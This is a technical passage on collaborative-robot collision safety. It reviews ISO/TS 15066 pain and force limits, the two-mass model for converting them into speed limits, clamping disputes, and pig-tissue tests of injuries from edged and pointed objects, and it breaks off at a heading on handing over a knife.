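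Experiments in South Korea add to the doubts. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) describes a clinical trial of the force at which an impact becomes painful. A machine struck 37 adults aged 19 to 32 at two places on the body with two differently shaped impactors. The trial measured thresholds for impacts directly instead of scaling up thresholds for slow presses, but it covered too few body sites and too narrow an age range to replace a table for the whole body.

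*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) separates the point where contact starts to hurt from the most pain a volunteer is willing to bear. The distinction matters for a specification because the first describes an unpleasant bump and the second is close to what people would refuse to tolerate. At the first four body points in its results, three-quarters of the volunteers had felt pain by the time pressure reached 23 to 73 newtons per square centimetre, depending on the point. ISO's lowest pressure limit for any part of the body is 110. The Mainz figures behind ISO's limits are local peaks, partly modelled, and a different probe or sensor could explain much of the difference. Until two laboratories test the same sites with the same equipment, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real.

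### What breaks bones and injures brains

Researchers cannot use volunteers to study serious injuries. They strike cadavers with a known mass at a known speed and check for fractures to find the energy at which a particular bone begins to break. They also use crash-test dummies, which do not break but contain sensors that record forces and accelerations. Accident investigators reconstruct real crashes, estimate the loads and match them to the victims' medical records.

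The best-known measure from this work is the Head Injury Criterion, which crash engineers calculate from the acceleration of the head:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × ā^2.5

Here ā is the average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity, with the times in seconds. The engineer tries every start and end time within a short window and keeps the largest result. Because the acceleration is raised to the power of 2.5, doubling it raises the value more than fivefold. US crash rules allow a value of up to 700 for a dummy the size of an average man, over a window of at most 15 milliseconds.

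A robot can stay far below that value and still hurt someone. If it hits a 4.5 kg head and accelerates it at about 12 times gravity for 15 milliseconds, the criterion comes to about 7, one-hundredth of the US limit. But the force on the head is over 500 newtons, about eight times what ISO permits on the face. The formula also doesn't include contact area, so it gives the same result for a padded forearm and a metal corner if both move the head the same way.

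Cadavers are similarly limited because they do not feel pain and, without circulation, do not bruise as a living person does. Kirschner and colleagues note that most available injury data come from clinical experience or severe car crashes and mainly concern the head, chest and neck, whereas a robot is more likely to injure someone's hand or fingers. Crash data are therefore of little use for deciding how hard a gripper may close on a thumb, though they can help an engineer rule out a skull fracture.

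Data on minor injuries are scarce. Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN) asked Fraunhofer IFF to review research published in German and English since 1945. The reviewers searched 245 databases and examined 1,036 papers (KAN, 2014). Only 100 papers linked a specific load to a specific effect on the body, and 37 of those were relevant to collaborative robots. The reviewers found no single physical quantity that could serve as a limit for every kind of load and every part of the body.

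### Does pain come before injury?

ISO used pain as a stand-in for injury because it lacked good data on minor injuries. The reasoning is that pain starts before damage occurs, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold also stays below the injury threshold. Pain is also much easier to study, because a volunteer can press a button when it starts, whereas no ethics committee would let researchers increase the force until it caused an injury.

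Muttray and colleagues in Mainz inspected the skin after every press. In 12,047 presses they found 173 cases of redness, 16 bruises, 12 small abrasions and 10 other irritations such as itching. All healed, and none of the bruises or abrasions came from the first press at a site. The researchers conclude that the thresholds are probably a safe limit for clamping healthy people at the sites tested.

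That is good evidence for a single slow press that stops when the person feels pain. But ISO sets the same limit for everyone. It permits a peak pressure of 260 newtons per square centimetre on the palm of the non-dominant hand, where a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 99 or less. The probe withdrew when they felt pain, so the experiment cannot show what would happen to their skin at 260, more than two and a half times the pressure that hurt them.

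All 16 bruises appeared after the same site had been pressed at least twice, sometimes on different days, and Muttray and colleagues suspect a cumulative effect. Comparing the loads they list for each bruise with the limits ISO later adopted shows that in ten cases, every recorded press at the site was within both the pressure and force limits. In one of these cases, a 65-year-old woman bruised at the pelvis, where ISO's force limit is 180 newtons, after presses of 14 and 19 newtons.

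Muttray and colleagues argue that this matters little in a factory because a company must investigate any clamping incident, so the same body part is unlikely to be trapped twice in quick succession. This reasoning does not apply to a robot that helps the same person dress every morning, or lifts them by the same parts of the body several times a day.

Limits measured in short pressing tests do not cover long contact, such as a support strap that stays in place for an hour. With the force rising at 5 newtons per second, a typical press on the fingertip lasted about 12 seconds. People who cannot shift their weight can develop pressure sores from lying in bed, even under pressures that do not hurt at first, because the pressure cuts off blood flow to the tissue.

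The argument also assumes that the person's nerves and tissue are in ordinary condition. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may feel nothing while a gripper squeezes their foot. A limit based on other people's pain still gives them some protection, but they will not pull away or complain if the robot exceeds it. People who have fragile skin or take blood thinners may be injured by a load that barely hurts, so a limit based on pain could be too high for them.

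### How much people differ

Pain thresholds varied widely even among the healthy volunteers. At the chewing muscle, the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 9 newtons or less, while the least sensitive tenth felt none below 26 newtons. At the fingertip of the non-dominant hand, the corresponding figures were 35 and 102 newtons. The researchers got similar results for the same person when they repeated the measurements about a week later, so most of this variation reflects real differences between people.

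Women's force thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's on average, but the difference was 8% on the back of the dominant hand and 39% on the breastbone. The average pressure threshold at the breastbone was 68 newtons per square centimetre for women and 106 for men, both below ISO's limit of 120.

Metalworkers, who made up 40 of the 100 volunteers, tended to have higher pain thresholds than the others, especially on the hands and legs. Muttray and colleagues suggest that people who are very sensitive to pain may avoid that kind of work, or that years of knocks change how workers judge pain. They also think anxious people stayed away from the experiment, since some of those invited declined for fear of the pain. This sample may be acceptable for setting a limit meant for factory workers, but visitors, office staff and the public are probably more sensitive on average than the volunteers.

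The evidence on age is mixed. In Mainz, thresholds rose by about 4% per decade of age, but the true effect could be zero. In *Age and Gender as Factors of Pressure Sensitivity of Pain-Free Persons*, Cámara, Gharbo and Egloff (2020) summarise earlier studies that found older people more sensitive than younger ones, although the size of the difference varied widely. The Mainz data cannot settle the question for old age because half of the volunteers were under 32 and the oldest was 66.

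### People the experiments left out

The Mainz researchers excluded pregnant women and people with heart disease, clotting disorders, skin diseases, weakened bones or chronic pain. They also excluded anyone taking painkillers or blood thinners. The experiment could have harmed some of these people, and illness would have made the results less clear. But many of the people who most need a care robot belong to one of these groups, and Muttray and colleagues state that their finding on bruises does not apply to sick people.

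Some older workers have these conditions too. DGUV asks workplaces to handle part of this through operating instructions that cover possible contacts and the operator's state of health. An employer can make adjustments for a handful of known staff, for example by moving a worker who takes blood thinners to another cell, but nobody can do this for everyone who passes a robot in a shop or hospital corridor.

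The youngest volunteer was 18, so the measurements don't cover children. Scaling adult limits down by body weight would be guesswork, because a child's bones, skin and proportions differ from an adult's. A child's head is also at the height of an adult's hands and hips, so a robot set up to touch adults only below the chest could hit a child in the face.

ISO's separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, covers robots for users "irrespective of age or capability" and allows physical contact. When ISO published the standard in 2014, it warned that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts. The standard is now due for revision.

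A broader set of limits is also taking longer than planned. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) is a draft report on force, pressure and energy limits for contact with any kind of machine. It does not cover the head or neck. ISO sent the draft back to the committee in February 2026.

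## Turning a body limit into a robot speed limit

ISO's limits are forces and pressures on the body. A robot's controller cannot set the force of an accidental collision, but it can limit how fast the arm is moving beforehand. Power and force limiting therefore needs a rule that converts a permitted force into a permitted speed. ISO/TS 15066 provides one that can be derived using only school physics.

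### Two masses and a spring

The model treats the arm as a single block of effective mass mR moving at speed v towards a second block, the body part, which has effective mass mH and starts at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the flesh. If the person is also moving, v is the relative speed, so a hand reaching towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second lowers the arm's permitted speed by the same amount.

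On contact the spring shortens, the arm slows down and the body part speeds up. The spring keeps shortening for as long as the arm is the faster of the two, so the force peaks at the moment when both move at the same speed, v*. The total momentum has not changed:

mR × v = (mR + mH) × v*

The two blocks together now have less kinetic energy than the arm had before contact. Substituting v* from the momentum equation gives the difference:

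½ × mR × v² − ½ × (mR + mH) × v*² = ½ × μ × v²

μ = (mR × mH) ÷ (mR + mH)

Engineers call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. The missing energy is in the spring. A spring squeezed by a distance x pushes back with a force F = kx and stores ½kx², which is the same as F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives:

½ × μ × v² = F² ÷ 2k

Replacing F with the highest permitted force and solving for speed gives the rule:

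v_max = F_max ÷ √(k × μ)

The permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force and inversely proportional to the square root of the flesh's stiffness, so the speed limit halves when the flesh is four times as stiff. Zanella and colleagues derive the same rule, but the last version in their paper mistakenly multiplies by the stored energy instead of the square root of twice that energy.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes ISO's derivation as assuming a fully inelastic collision, meaning one with no rebound. Real collisions involve some rebound, but Zanella and colleagues show that this does not change the peak force, because the force peaks before the two bodies start to separate.

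### A worked example for the hand

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces ISO's inputs for twelve body regions. For hands and fingers, the stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre, the effective mass is 0.6 kg, and the force limit is 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 newtons for a brief impact.

Take the Panda, the Franka Emika research arm, with nothing in its gripper. ISO's method gives it an effective mass of 5.545 kg. The reduced mass is then 0.54 kg, and the rule gives:

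v_max = 280 ÷ √(75,000 × 0.54) ≈ 1.39 metres per second

At that speed the arm carries about 5.4 joules, but the flesh of the hand absorbs only about 0.5. Most of the rest stays in the arm, and the hand now moves with it at about 1.25 metres per second. If the hand then hits a shelf, the calculation does not cover that second collision.

In this model the flesh compresses by less than 4 millimetres, and the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact. A robot that takes a tenth of a second to react cannot reduce that peak, so it must already be moving slowly enough at contact.

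Now suppose the hand is flat against a bench. It cannot recoil, so the calculation treats its mass as infinite, and the reduced mass becomes the full 5.545 kg of the arm. With the limit for sustained contact, the rule gives:

v_max = 140 ÷ √(75,000 × 5.545) ≈ 0.22 metres per second

The bench has cut the permitted speed to less than a sixth. Speed falls by a factor of two because the force limit is halved, and by a further factor of 3.2 because the hand cannot move.

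### Force, pressure and contact area

The calculation so far uses only the force limit, but a contact must also satisfy the pressure limit. An engineer multiplies the permitted pressure by the contact area to get a second permitted force, then uses the lower of the two forces in the rule.

On the back of the non-dominant hand, the pressure limit is 190 newtons per square centimetre, or 380 for a brief impact. If a corner of the gripper strikes the hand over 0.2 square centimetres, the brief-impact limit allows only 76 newtons. This lowers the permitted speed from 1.39 to 0.38 metres per second. For a clamped hand, the permitted speed is 0.06 metres per second. The force limit is stricter than the pressure limit when the contact area exceeds about 0.74 square centimetres.

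Those figures assume even pressure across the contact, which is rare. ISO's limits apply to the peak pressure, which was about five times the average when the Mainz probe pressed on the breastbone. If the ratio were the same here, the corner's permitted speed would fall to about a fifth of the figures above, and pressure would remain the stricter limit for contact areas up to nearly 4 square centimetres.

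Zanella and colleagues, by contrast, describe ISO's force limits as typically calculated for a contact area of at most one square centimetre, and conclude that doubling the area lets the robot move twice as fast. That is true only while pressure is the stricter limit, because the force limits come from separate injury research and do not rise when the load is spread over a larger area.

ISO's draft report on contact with machinery may eventually simplify this step. The draft includes limits on energy per unit area, such as 0.18 joules per square centimetre for its mildest group of impacts. The half-joule in the worked example would have to spread over about 3 square centimetres of the hand to meet that limit.

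Padding increases the area and also absorbs energy. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, add the energy stored in the pad to ISO's equation:

½ × μ × v² = F² ÷ 2k + ½ × ks × d²

Here ks is the stiffness of the pad and d is how far it can compress. Their pad compresses by 16 millimetres and stores up to 0.38 joules, nearly three times the energy a clamped hand may absorb at 140 newtons. On a UR10e, a larger arm than the Panda, the pad raises the calculated speed limit for a clamped hand from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second.

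Svarny and colleagues then measured 2,250 collisions on three robots. The extended equation predicted forces better than ISO's when the arm had a pad, but the pad's benefit depended heavily on whether the struck object could move. On the UR10e, padding alone cut the peak force by about 40% when the measuring device could slide away, but by only 6% on average when it was fixed. It would therefore be unwise to double the speed of a padded arm where it could clamp a hand without first measuring the resulting force.

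### How heavy the arm is

ISO estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it carries:

mR = M ÷ 2 + mL

An integrator can estimate the robot's effective mass from a data sheet if the manufacturer publishes the masses of the moving parts. But this gives a single value, while the real effective mass varies with the robot's pose and direction of motion.

A hinged bar shows how large the error can be. Suppose a uniform 9 kg bar swings from a hinge at one end. Its effective mass is 3 kg for someone struck by the tip and 12 kg for someone struck by the midpoint. A push along the bar towards the hinge cannot move it, so its effective mass in that direction is infinite. ISO's formula gives 4.5 kg in every case, which is too high at the tip and far too low at the midpoint.

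Oussama Khatib's formula does the same calculation for an arm with many joints:

1 ÷ mR = uᵀ × J × M⁻¹ × Jᵀ × u

In this formula, u is the direction of contact. The matrix M describes how hard the joints are to accelerate in the arm's current pose, and J relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the contact point. Engineers call the result the reflected mass. It becomes very large in poses like the one in the push along the bar, where the joints cannot yield in the direction of contact. ISO/TS 15066 tells integrators to avoid contact near such poses.

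*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* calls the half-mass estimate incorrect and recommends the reflected mass instead. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments comparing the two, published by Robin Kirschner and colleagues in 2021. The half-mass estimate often slowed the robot unnecessarily, but in some poses it missed effects that could endanger people. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) maps impact forces at different heights and distances from the robot's base and attributes the pattern to changes in effective mass.

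The error matters more for a clamped hand than for a free one. If the Panda were twice as heavy, its speed limit for a free hand would fall only from 1.39 to 1.36 metres per second, because the reduced mass depends mostly on the light hand. For a clamped hand, the limit would fall from 0.22 to 0.15 metres per second.

In one set of tests, the reflected mass gave worse predictions than ISO's mass, even though it describes the arm better. In *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues drove four commercial robots into a fixed measuring device with the stiffness of a hand, at speeds that should have kept the force within 280 newtons. For the Franka arm, ISO's mass of 5.54 kg led to a speed of 0.40 metres per second, and the device recorded 289 newtons in one position and 228 in another. The reflected mass of 2.9 kg led to a speed of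 0.55 metres per second and forces of 413 and 347 newtons.

ISO's high estimate of the mass had apparently been making up for the model's omission of the robot's motors. The model's blocks coast into each other, but a real arm's motors may keep pushing until the controller detects the collision and reacts. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues say that a realistic model would need the robot's contact sensitivity, force thresholds and braking distances, and would be highly complex. They recommend using measured maps of force against speed and position for such contacts.

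Svarny and colleagues found errors in both directions. The impulse they measured in some slow collisions with the UR10e implied a mass of about 60 kg, although the robot's calculated effective mass was 12.5 kg. In other configurations, a robot could move at up to four times ISO's calculated speed and still meet the force limit. An engineer who replaces ISO's mass with the smaller reflected mass, and changes nothing else, may remove a safety margin without knowing what it covered.

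### How heavy and stiff the body is

The human masses in ISO's table differ from the actual masses of the body parts. Zanella and colleagues give the forearm of an average man as about 1.4 kg, but ISO uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, and ISO uses 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull a leg out of the way.

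Overestimating the body's mass lowers the permitted speed, so these choices are cautious. The same applies to smaller hands. If a hand has an effective mass of 0.4 kg, the calculated limit rises to about 1.67 metres per second, and a robot that keeps to 1.39 metres per second produces less force than the calculation predicts. This does not establish whether the smaller hand tolerates the same force.

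When a worker braces a hand, for example by pushing a part into place with a stiff wrist, a robot arm that hits it from the front has to move more than the hand's 0.6 kg. If it has to move 2 kg, the speed limit falls from 1.39 to 0.84 metres per second. A risk assessment that looks only for places where a hand could be trapped would miss this case, because no bench or wall is involved.

Errors in stiffness matter less because of the square root. If a bony knuckle is twice as stiff as ISO's figure for the hand, the permitted speed should be about 30% lower. Differences in stiffness between body regions are still large enough to affect the speed limit. ISO's stiffness for the abdomen is 10 newtons per millimetre, less than a seventh of the figure for the hand, so the abdomen can take a fairly fast bump despite its lower force limit.

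### What the robot loses by not knowing what it may hit

Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the Panda across its workspace. They placed the end of the arm at points on a 5-centimetre grid, always facing down and carrying nothing, and worked out the reflected mass in 20 directions at each point. The table gives their average limits in metres per second for a body part that can recoil, followed by the limits with ISO's fixed mass, converted here from the percentages they report.

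| Body region | Free to recoil, reflected mass (average) | Free to recoil, ISO mass | Clamped, ISO mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.217 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Skull and forehead | 0.283 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Neck | 1.615 | 1.36 | 0.29 |
| Chest | 1.546 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Abdomen | 1.735 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.687 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Hands and fingers | 2.209 | 1.99 | 0.31 |
| Lower legs | 0.828 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

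The speeds for the hand are too high. Under the rule, they imply force limits of 400 newtons for a brief impact and 200 for a clamped hand, while ISO's limits are 280 and 140. The 200 may be a pressure limit mistaken for a force limit, since ISO permits 200 newtons per square centimetre on the back of the dominant hand. With ISO's force limits, the three speeds become about 1.55, 1.39 and 0.22 metres per second. The figures for the chest imply a limit of about 155 newtons instead of ISO's 140, and those for the forehead imply about 120 instead of 130.

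An integrator also could not safely program these averages as speed limits, because they imply a typical reflected mass of about 1.7 kg, well below the 3 to 6 kg quoted earlier for the same arm. In poses where the reflected mass is higher, the real limit is lower. To use the reflected mass safely, the controller has to recalculate it as the arm moves, and it needs the direction in which a collision would occur.

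A robot that cannot detect where on the body it might hit someone needs the speed limit for the face. With ISO's mass and the assumption that the head could be trapped, that limit is 0.10 metres per second wherever the robot moves. Moving a part one metre then takes about 10 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds at the average limit for a free forearm.

Zanella and colleagues conclude that a robot able to recognise less sensitive regions could move more than ten times as fast. But their comparison also gives the faster robot the reflected mass and the information that nothing will trap the person. Recognising the region alone would allow a smaller increase. If a body part can recoil, the average limit for the forearm is about eight times the limit for the face. If it might be clamped, the forearm's advantage falls to about 3.4 times, and the hand's to about 2.2 with ISO's forces. A camera that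 recognises hands, but not whether they are trapped, would therefore let the robot move only a little faster near a bench or fixture.

An integrator can get some of the gain without cameras by using monitored limits on the arm's range to keep it away from the head, as DGUV already asks. If the arm cannot reach anyone's head or neck, the hand has the lowest clamped limit of the remaining body regions, and the permitted speed rises from 0.10 to 0.22 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues note that most industrial installations lack advanced perception, partly because the technology is immature and partly because smaller firms prefer something simpler and cheaper.

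### The dispute over clamping

Zanella and colleagues argue that ISO's approach underestimates clamping forces. As they describe it, ISO lowers the permitted force for sustained contact but leaves the mass of the body part unchanged, as if a trapped hand could still recoil. For a 140 newton limit and a 0.6 kg hand, the rule gives a speed limit of 0.69 metres per second. If the hand cannot move, the same spring model gives a force of about 448 newtons at that speed, more than three times the permitted force.

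The mistake is larger for lighter body parts. ISO's effective mass for the chest is 40 kg, so even a free chest hardly recoils during the impact, and treating it as immovable raises the predicted force by only about 7%. The difference is largest for the neck, hands and arms, and hands are also the part a robot at a bench is most likely to trap.

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 provides the spring model only for transient contact and has no model for a trapped body part. ISO's defenders could therefore argue that nobody should use the rule this way, and that leaving a gap is a smaller fault than giving a wrong number. But the paper also shows how an integrator could still make this mistake. If the integrator classifies contact by its duration, as a white paper from the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA suggests, a quick blow to a hand on a bench counts as transient,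 and the integrator would use the formula for a free hand. For the four robots Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues tested, this reading allowed speeds of 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second. They did not run those tests on the hand because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most their measuring device could take.

A better defence is that measurements can override the calculation. DGUV tells integrators to measure the forces wherever they lack experience of a contact, and to fix the measuring device in place even when the test represents a bump in free space. Like a trapped hand, a fixed device cannot recoil, so the test would show if a speed calculated on the assumption of recoil was too high. Where a design cannot fully prevent clamping, DGUV allows it only on the arms and hands. It also requires a way for a trapped person to get free.

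Sources still disagree about how to limit force in the first few milliseconds of contact. For a clamped hand, DGUV allows the initial peak to reach the short-contact limit of 280 newtons, as long as the lasting force stays within 140. Under the spring model, that permits a speed of 0.43 metres per second, about twice the 0.22 permitted by the stricter approach of Zanella and colleagues. DGUV's reading fits the reason for the higher limit, since a peak is just as brief whether or not the hand can move. But the evidence for doubling the limits is thin, so 0.22 is the better starting point for a cell that nobody has measured yet.

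Engineers at the robot manufacturer ABB have tried to fill the gap by extending ISO's approach. Their model estimates peak forces and permissible speeds when a body part is caught between the arm and its surroundings (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022, *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration*).

The opposite mistake, also common, is to treat every body part as clamped. Zanella and colleagues criticise control methods that do this by requiring the arm's entire kinetic energy to stay below what the flesh can absorb. For a hand in free air with a limit of 280 newtons, this requirement cuts the permitted speed from 1.39 to 0.43 metres per second. They would apply the stricter rule only where the surroundings could trap someone, which requires the integrator or the robot's sensors to identify those places.

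### Contact that continues

A speed limit does little to protect a person once the robot is already touching them. If the arm and a shoulder move together, or both stand still, their relative speed is zero, so the arm meets any limit on relative speed no matter how hard its motors push. The robot's controller then needs to limit force directly.

ISO's limits for quasi-static contact cap that force, but they do not depend on how long the contact lasts or how often it happens. Zanella and colleagues say this matters in work such as assembling parts together, carrying a load together and physically guiding a person. A worker who carries panels with a robot might feel a steady push of 60 newtons through the hands all day. That is well within the limit of 140 newtons at every moment, but the repeated load could still strain muscles and joints over time, which collision limits do not account for.

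ISO's draft report offers a partial answer. It sorts contacts by type and frequency, with separate groups for impacts, sustained or trapping contact, and sliding, in which the surface also drags on the skin. Sliding matters for a robot that washes someone or pulls on a sleeve, because its arm or the cloth can chafe skin even when pressing lightly. The two-mass model can't predict this chafing at any speed, mass or stiffness because it includes no sideways force.

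## Sharp objects and handing them to a person

The two-mass model also fails for blades, because it treats flesh as a spring that pushes back harder the more the robot squeezes it. Skin behaves this way under a blade only until it splits. After that, the blade can sink deeper with little increase in force, so an engineer can't calculate the wound's depth from the hand's stiffness.

### Why blunt limits do not cover edges

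Skin breaks when too much energy goes into too small an area. A knife edge 0.02 millimetres wide that touches 2 centimetres of skin has a contact area of 0.004 square centimetres. The skin under the edge takes 250 times as much energy per unit area as it would if the same blow were spread over one square centimetre.

Applying ISO's pressure limit to that tiny area would leave a robot able to do very little. On the back of the hand, the limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre would allow only 0.76 newtons, about the weight of an 80-gram object. Nobody could check compliance either, because the area depends on how sharp the blade is and changes as the blade sinks in. The force limit is too loose, since it allows 140 newtons on the hand however sharp the object is.

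In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) note that the standards base their thresholds on contact areas of at least one square centimetre and advise integrators to avoid contact with edges and corners. They doubt that integrators can always follow this advice. A robot that drives screws or fits circuit boards has to hold something with a point or an edge, and the tool can slip.

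### Early tests with real knives

Sami Haddadin's group at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, began testing robots with sharp tools in the 2000s. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) reported what they believed were the first such robotics experiments on biological tissue in *Evaluation of Collision Detection and Reaction for a Human-Friendly Robot*. Until then, researchers had mostly studied blunt impacts.

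The news report *Researchers study knife-wielding robots (w/ Video)* (2010) describes later tests. A 14 kg robot arm with torque sensors in every joint stabbed and cut a leg of pork and a lump of silicone, using knives, scissors, a scalpel and a screwdriver. Some of the wounds made with collision detection off would have been deep enough to kill a person. Turning detection on made the cuts shallower and sometimes prevented them. Haddadin also let the robot strike his own arm with detection on. The researchers still had reservations about ever training household robots to use blades.

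*Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) combined such tests with forensic data. In one trial the arm pushed a kitchen knife into silicone at 0.25 metres per second, the speed ISO recommended for collaborative robots at the time. With no reaction from the controller, the knife went in 35 millimetres and the force reached 220 newtons. That is below the 280 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 later allowed for a brief blunt impact on the hand.

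The same trial shows why collision detection helps more with a knife than with a blunt arm. The force of a blunt impact on the hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds, before most robots can react. At 0.25 metres per second, a knife takes at least 140 milliseconds to go in 35 millimetres. An arm that reacts after 100 milliseconds pushes the blade in 25 millimetres before it starts to brake, while one that reacts after 10 milliseconds pushes it in only 2.5 millimetres. Fast detection can therefore turn a deep stab into a shallow one, but it cannot prevent the first cut.

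The group then tried to use injury data to control the robot's motion. *On making robots understand safety* (2012) proposes a supervisor that sets speed limits based on the arm's reflected mass, its speed and the shape of whatever might hit the person. The supervisor needs injury data for many shapes, but little existed for sharp ones.

### What edges and points did to pig feet

Kirschner, Haddadin and colleagues have since collected some of those data on pig feet. They used the dew claws, the small toes at the back of the foot, to stand in for human fingers. In two of the three studies, they also used the foot to represent the back of the hand.

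All three studies used the same set of aluminium shapes. The "wedge" is a ridge with a 90-degree angle. The "edge", despite its name, is the pointed corner of a tetrahedron. The "sheet" is about 1.5 millimetres thick, like a circuit board. The researchers neither rounded the shapes' edges nor honed them like a knife.

In the drop tests of 2024, a falling weight struck a claw that could not recoil. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues made 351 such impacts with masses of 0.5 to 8 kg and speeds of 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Most left an imprint or a cut. Above 1 metre per second, a mass of 0.6 kg was enough for the edge to reach muscle, and 2.6 kg was enough for the sheet to damage bone. They concluded that a robot could avoid open wounds by staying below 0.5 metres per second, or by moving at up to 1 metre per second if its effective mass was low enough. In their next paper, they describe the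 same data more cautiously, writing that speeds of 0.25 metres per second and above "easily caused skin cuts".

The researchers also tested the data on a real robot arm, which pushed a screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second towards a claw placed against a wooden wall. The screwdriver hit the bone 16 times and left eight imprints but no wounds. A circuit board moving at 0.2 metres per second left 13 imprints in 13 hits, and no wounds. With the arm posed to have an effective mass under 2 kg, these impacts carried only about 0.008 and 0.04 joules respectively. The results support slow work with such tools but provide little evidence about whether faster work is safe.

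In the pendulum tests in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, the struck limb was free to swing away. One pendulum carried the pig tissue and had an effective mass of 2.6 or 6.4 kg, to represent part or all of a human arm. The other represented a robot of about 3 to 9 kg and struck the tissue at a right angle. The table gives the share of the 720 impacts that cut the skin, first for the lighter limb and then for the heavier one.

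| Shape | Robot speed up to 2 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 20% / 32% | 0% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
| Edge (pointed corner) | 54% / 63% | 25% / 32% | 0% / 17% |
| Sheet | 41% / 40% | 6% / 6% | 0% / 0% |

These percentages show that slowing down helps a great deal and that a pointed corner is the worst of the three shapes. They depend on the mix of masses and speeds the researchers chose, so they are not the chance that a working robot will cut someone. Injuring a limb that could swing away took more than twice the mass and speed needed to injure a clamped one. Fingers fared worse than the back of the hand, and injuries to tendon or bone occurred only near the tip of the claw, where the skin is thin and stretched over bone.

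### Blows at an angle

A tool rarely hits a hand at exactly 90 degrees, so Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) made another 1,080 pendulum impacts at 45 and 70 degrees, so that the shape scraped along the skin as it struck. They used speeds of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres per second and robot masses from about 1.4 to 9.5 kg.

Cuts, abrasions or tendon injuries resulted from 11% of the impacts at 45 degrees and 19% of those at 70 degrees. These rates exclude the 409 imprints. Cuts outnumbered abrasions by 80 to 19 at 70 degrees, whereas at 45 degrees there were 27 cuts and 31 abrasions.

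The lowest energy that produced an open wound was 0.78 joules for the edge, 1.10 for the sheet and 2.68 for the wedge. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues reanalysed their earlier data and found that angled impacts needed more than twice as much energy to cause injury as perpendicular ones. An engineer who cannot predict the angle should therefore use the perpendicular figures.

Serious wounds began not far above these values. One tendon injury (class S2) occurred at 2.87 joules, about the energy of a 1.4 kg mass moving at 2 metres per second.

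### From joules to a speed limit

Rearranging the formula for kinetic energy gives the speed that matches an energy limit E:

v = √(2E ÷ m)

An arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg has 0.78 joules of kinetic energy at about 0.53 metres per second. The last column of the table halves the energy to allow for a perpendicular blow, but the real difference was more than twofold, so even the speeds in that column are slightly too high.

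| Shape | Lowest energy with an open wound | Speed at 3 kg | Speed at 5.5 kg | Speed at 5.5 kg with half the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge (pointed corner) | 0.78 J | 0.72 m/s | 0.53 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Sheet | 1.10 J | 0.86 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| Wedge | 2.68 J | 1.34 m/s | 0.99 m/s | 0.70 m/s |

By comparison, ISO's force limit allowed the same arm to hit a free hand with a blunt surface at 1.39 metres per second. At that speed, the arm carries about seven times the energy limit for the edge.

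Programming 0.53 metres per second as a safe speed would be a mistake, because the study does not establish the energy at which wounds begin. The lightest pendulum with the edge had a mass of 1.43 kg and carried about 0.72 joules at 1 metre per second, so 0.78 joules is close to the lowest energy tested. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues acknowledge that a few cuts occurred even at their lowest settings, and they call for tests at lower energies.

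The energy limit also counts all of the arm's kinetic energy, because a controller can limit that. This is cautious if the hand is free, since by the two-mass model a 5.5 kg arm at 0.53 metres per second puts only about a tenth of its energy into a 0.6 kg hand. But a hand flat on a bench may have to absorb the full 0.78 joules, which is more than the pig tissue absorbed in the test that produced the figure. The drop tests are a better guide for places where the robot could trap a hand. In those tests, masses that left only imprints were mostly below 4 kg, even at low speeds. At 0.25 metres per second, 4 kg carries 0.125 joules, the same energy as a 5.5 kg arm at 0.21 metres per second.

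Pig skin is another source of error. It can be up to 6 millimetres thick, while the skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3, and the heat treatment at the slaughterhouse makes it tougher. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues repeated their drop tests on chicken drumsticks, whose skin is thinner than a person's. The edge cut pig skin at an average of 496 newtons and chicken skin at 78. Human skin may lie somewhere in that wide range. Dead tissue also can't show bruising, and tests on feet don't measure injury to a throat or the inside of a wrist.

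The biggest problem with applying these results to knives is the shape of the test objects. A 90-degree aluminium corner is much blunter than a kitchen knife, and none of these tests involved drawing a honed blade across the skin, as in slicing. The results suit screwdrivers, brackets and circuit boards. No comparable energy limit exists for a real blade, so a specification has to control where the blade points and who is near it, as well as how fast it moves.

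### A specification for handing over a knife

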